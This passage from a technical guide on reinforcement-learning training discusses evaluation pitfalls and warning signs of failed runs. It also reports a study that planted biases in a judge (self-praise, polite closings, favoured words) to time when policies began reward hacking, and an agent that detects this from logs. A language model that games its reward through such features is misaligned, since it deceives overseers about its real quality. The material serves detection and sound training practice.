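The first model's accuracy nearly tripled when measured with its own reward. Most of that gain came from using the tags more often, in 89.0% of answers, up from 41.7%. The second model seems to have improved when it sampled its answers, as it did during training, but got worse when it always chose the most probable next token. The last two rows differ in both test problems and measures, so the reversal has more than one possible cause.

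All these runs used a single random seed and only 100 training problems. The judge graded 50 answers per model, so the drop from 46% to 32% is a difference of seven answers. The growth in tag use is better evidence, because it was large and has an obvious explanation. The clearest result came from a run that rewarded only the format: correct format rose from 43.8% to 100%, while accuracy, scored on the last number in each answer, fell from 22.8% to 2.5%.

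A company should choose its test prompts, sampling settings and answer check before training, and use the same ones at every checkpoint. At least one measure should use different code from the reward function.

### Warning signs from failed runs

Verma's book is one practitioner's account of training on one to eight GPUs, mostly with programmed rewards. It recommends watching five quantities besides the mean reward:

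- entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens
- the standard deviation of the reward
- the KL divergence from the starting model
- the size of the gradient
- the share of outputs with format errors

As starting points, Verma suggests alarms such as entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps and KL divergence above about 0.5. According to Verma, such alarms tend to give 30 to 100 steps' warning before the reward visibly breaks down. The KL threshold in particular can't be copied without checking units, since some software averages the divergence over tokens and some sums it over the response.

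The best-documented case is a search agent trained on a weighted sum of five rewards for correct answers and good search behaviour. By step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the length limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit was probably not the cause. Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but regular held-out tests would have shown the drop in accuracy by step 1,000.

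Verma also tried to find out which parts of the reward mattered. The experiments that changed the reward's overall structure finished, but most of those that removed single terms did not. One ran out of memory around step 618, another stopped at about step 250, and a third had not started. The evidence that the weighted sum caused trouble is therefore stronger than the evidence about any one term. The alarms come from runs that went wrong, so they don't show how often a healthy run would set them off.

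The table combines Verma's warning signs with the faults described earlier.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and length rise, correctness doesn't | Length bonus, judge's preference for length, or loss divided by response length | Score padded and unpadded copies, then inspect the software's averaging rule |
| Training judge's score rises, held-out judge prefers older answers | Policy exploits the training judge | Read the pairs on which the judges disagree most |
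| Format reaches 100%, correctness falls | Format reward has too much influence | Calculate each term's share of variance within groups |
| Rewards tie within groups, but the answers differ | Prompts too easy or too hard, or rubric too generous | Read tied groups with high and low scores |
| Rewards tie, answers are nearly identical, entropy is close to zero | Policy has stopped exploring | Return to an earlier checkpoint and check the learning rate and the limit on updates |
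| Every response reaches the token limit | Pressure towards length, or a stalled run | Count answers cut off before their conclusion |
| KL divergence jumps and text repeats | KL penalty too weak for a flawed reward | Find the term that pays for the repeated text |
| Format errors appear in testing but not in training | Prompts laid out differently in the two programs | Compare the exact text sent to the model |
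| Accuracy rises by the training check only | Policy has learned the check's format | Grade a sample by hand |
| Answers get shorter and lose their caveats | Length control too strong | Compare with a run without it |

These causes are guesses to investigate, and several can occur together. A small test set can also produce a false symptom. In one of Verma's comparisons, the ranking of models changed when the test set grew from 36 to 500 samples.

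### Planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, so it is hard to say whether a warning came in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting known biases in a judge. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes

training reward = clean rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

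where the bonus is 1 if a response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, polite closing phrases, praise of the answer itself and a rigid three-part structure. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench), with one bias per run. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which two things had happened: the training reward had pulled away from the clean score, and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

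The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It never adopted polite closings on VerInstruct or the three-part structure on HealthBench, perhaps because both were rare there. The last column gives the date an agent estimated, as described below.

| Planted bias | Dataset | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite closings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
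| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Three-part structure | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. It is 1 if the feature was equally common in both and below 1 if it was more common in bad answers. Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner when the ratio was higher. Self-praise was more common in bad answers at first, so the clean score discouraged it for hundreds of steps. The pattern is based on three runs per dataset, but a company can calculate the same ratio from its starting policy's samples and monitor the features with the highest ratios first.

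A smaller bonus delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. For the favoured words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3. With the 0.5 bonus, the share of high-scoring answers containing the words then rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The three-part structure spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% whatever the size of the bonus. Even when asked to use this structure, Qwen3-4B did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

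### Dating the start of hacking from logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and training rewards, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. The agent compares early and late answers and guesses what the shortcut is. It then measures how common the shortcut is at different steps and searches the period when it spread.

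The better version found hacking in all six runs, with errors totaling 120 steps. The three-part structure accounted for 82 of those steps, a habit that grew so gradually that the researchers' own estimates of when it began ranged from step 301 to step 443. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also raised an alarm in every run, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which judged 16 checkpoints one at a time, missed three of the six runs, and showing it the rewards didn't help.

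The agent was better at identifying when the hacking began than what kind of hacking it was. On HealthBench, it described the favoured words as length inflation and the polite closings as padding with commentary, so a person would still have to read the answers before changing the reward. It also worked from the logs of finished runs, and hacking occurred in all six. The experiment therefore doesn't show how early the agent would detect hacking in a live run, or how often it would raise a false alarm in a run without hacking.

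An employee can follow the same method by hand. If the latest high-scoring answers all say the fix is guaranteed to work, the employee can count the answers that make this claim at every fiftieth step, find where it becomes common and read the answers around that point. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints isn't enough. An earlier version of the agent did so in one run and put the start of the behavior at step 631 instead of 116.

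### Faults that can pass every test

A held-out judge may share the training judge's weaknesses even if it comes from another model family. In CHERRL, a policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, while a policy trained without the bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored higher (10.5 against 8.5), so relying on Arena-Hard alone would have meant choosing the policy that did worse on IFBench.

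Rare faults are easy to miss as well. If one answer in 1,000 tells customers to erase their settings, someone who reads 100 answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Selecting the best of 64 samples can reveal only faults that the starting policy already produces. A trick that appears in one answer in 10,000 will appear in fewer than 1% of these groups of 64, but training can make it common once a few samples have earned a high reward.

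The hand-written answers cover only the faults someone thought of, and the other tests rely on a judge, a program or a reader to identify a good answer. None of these tests can show whether the customer's router stopped dropping its connection. To learn that, the company would have to release the assistant to a small share of its customers and count how many come back with the same problem.
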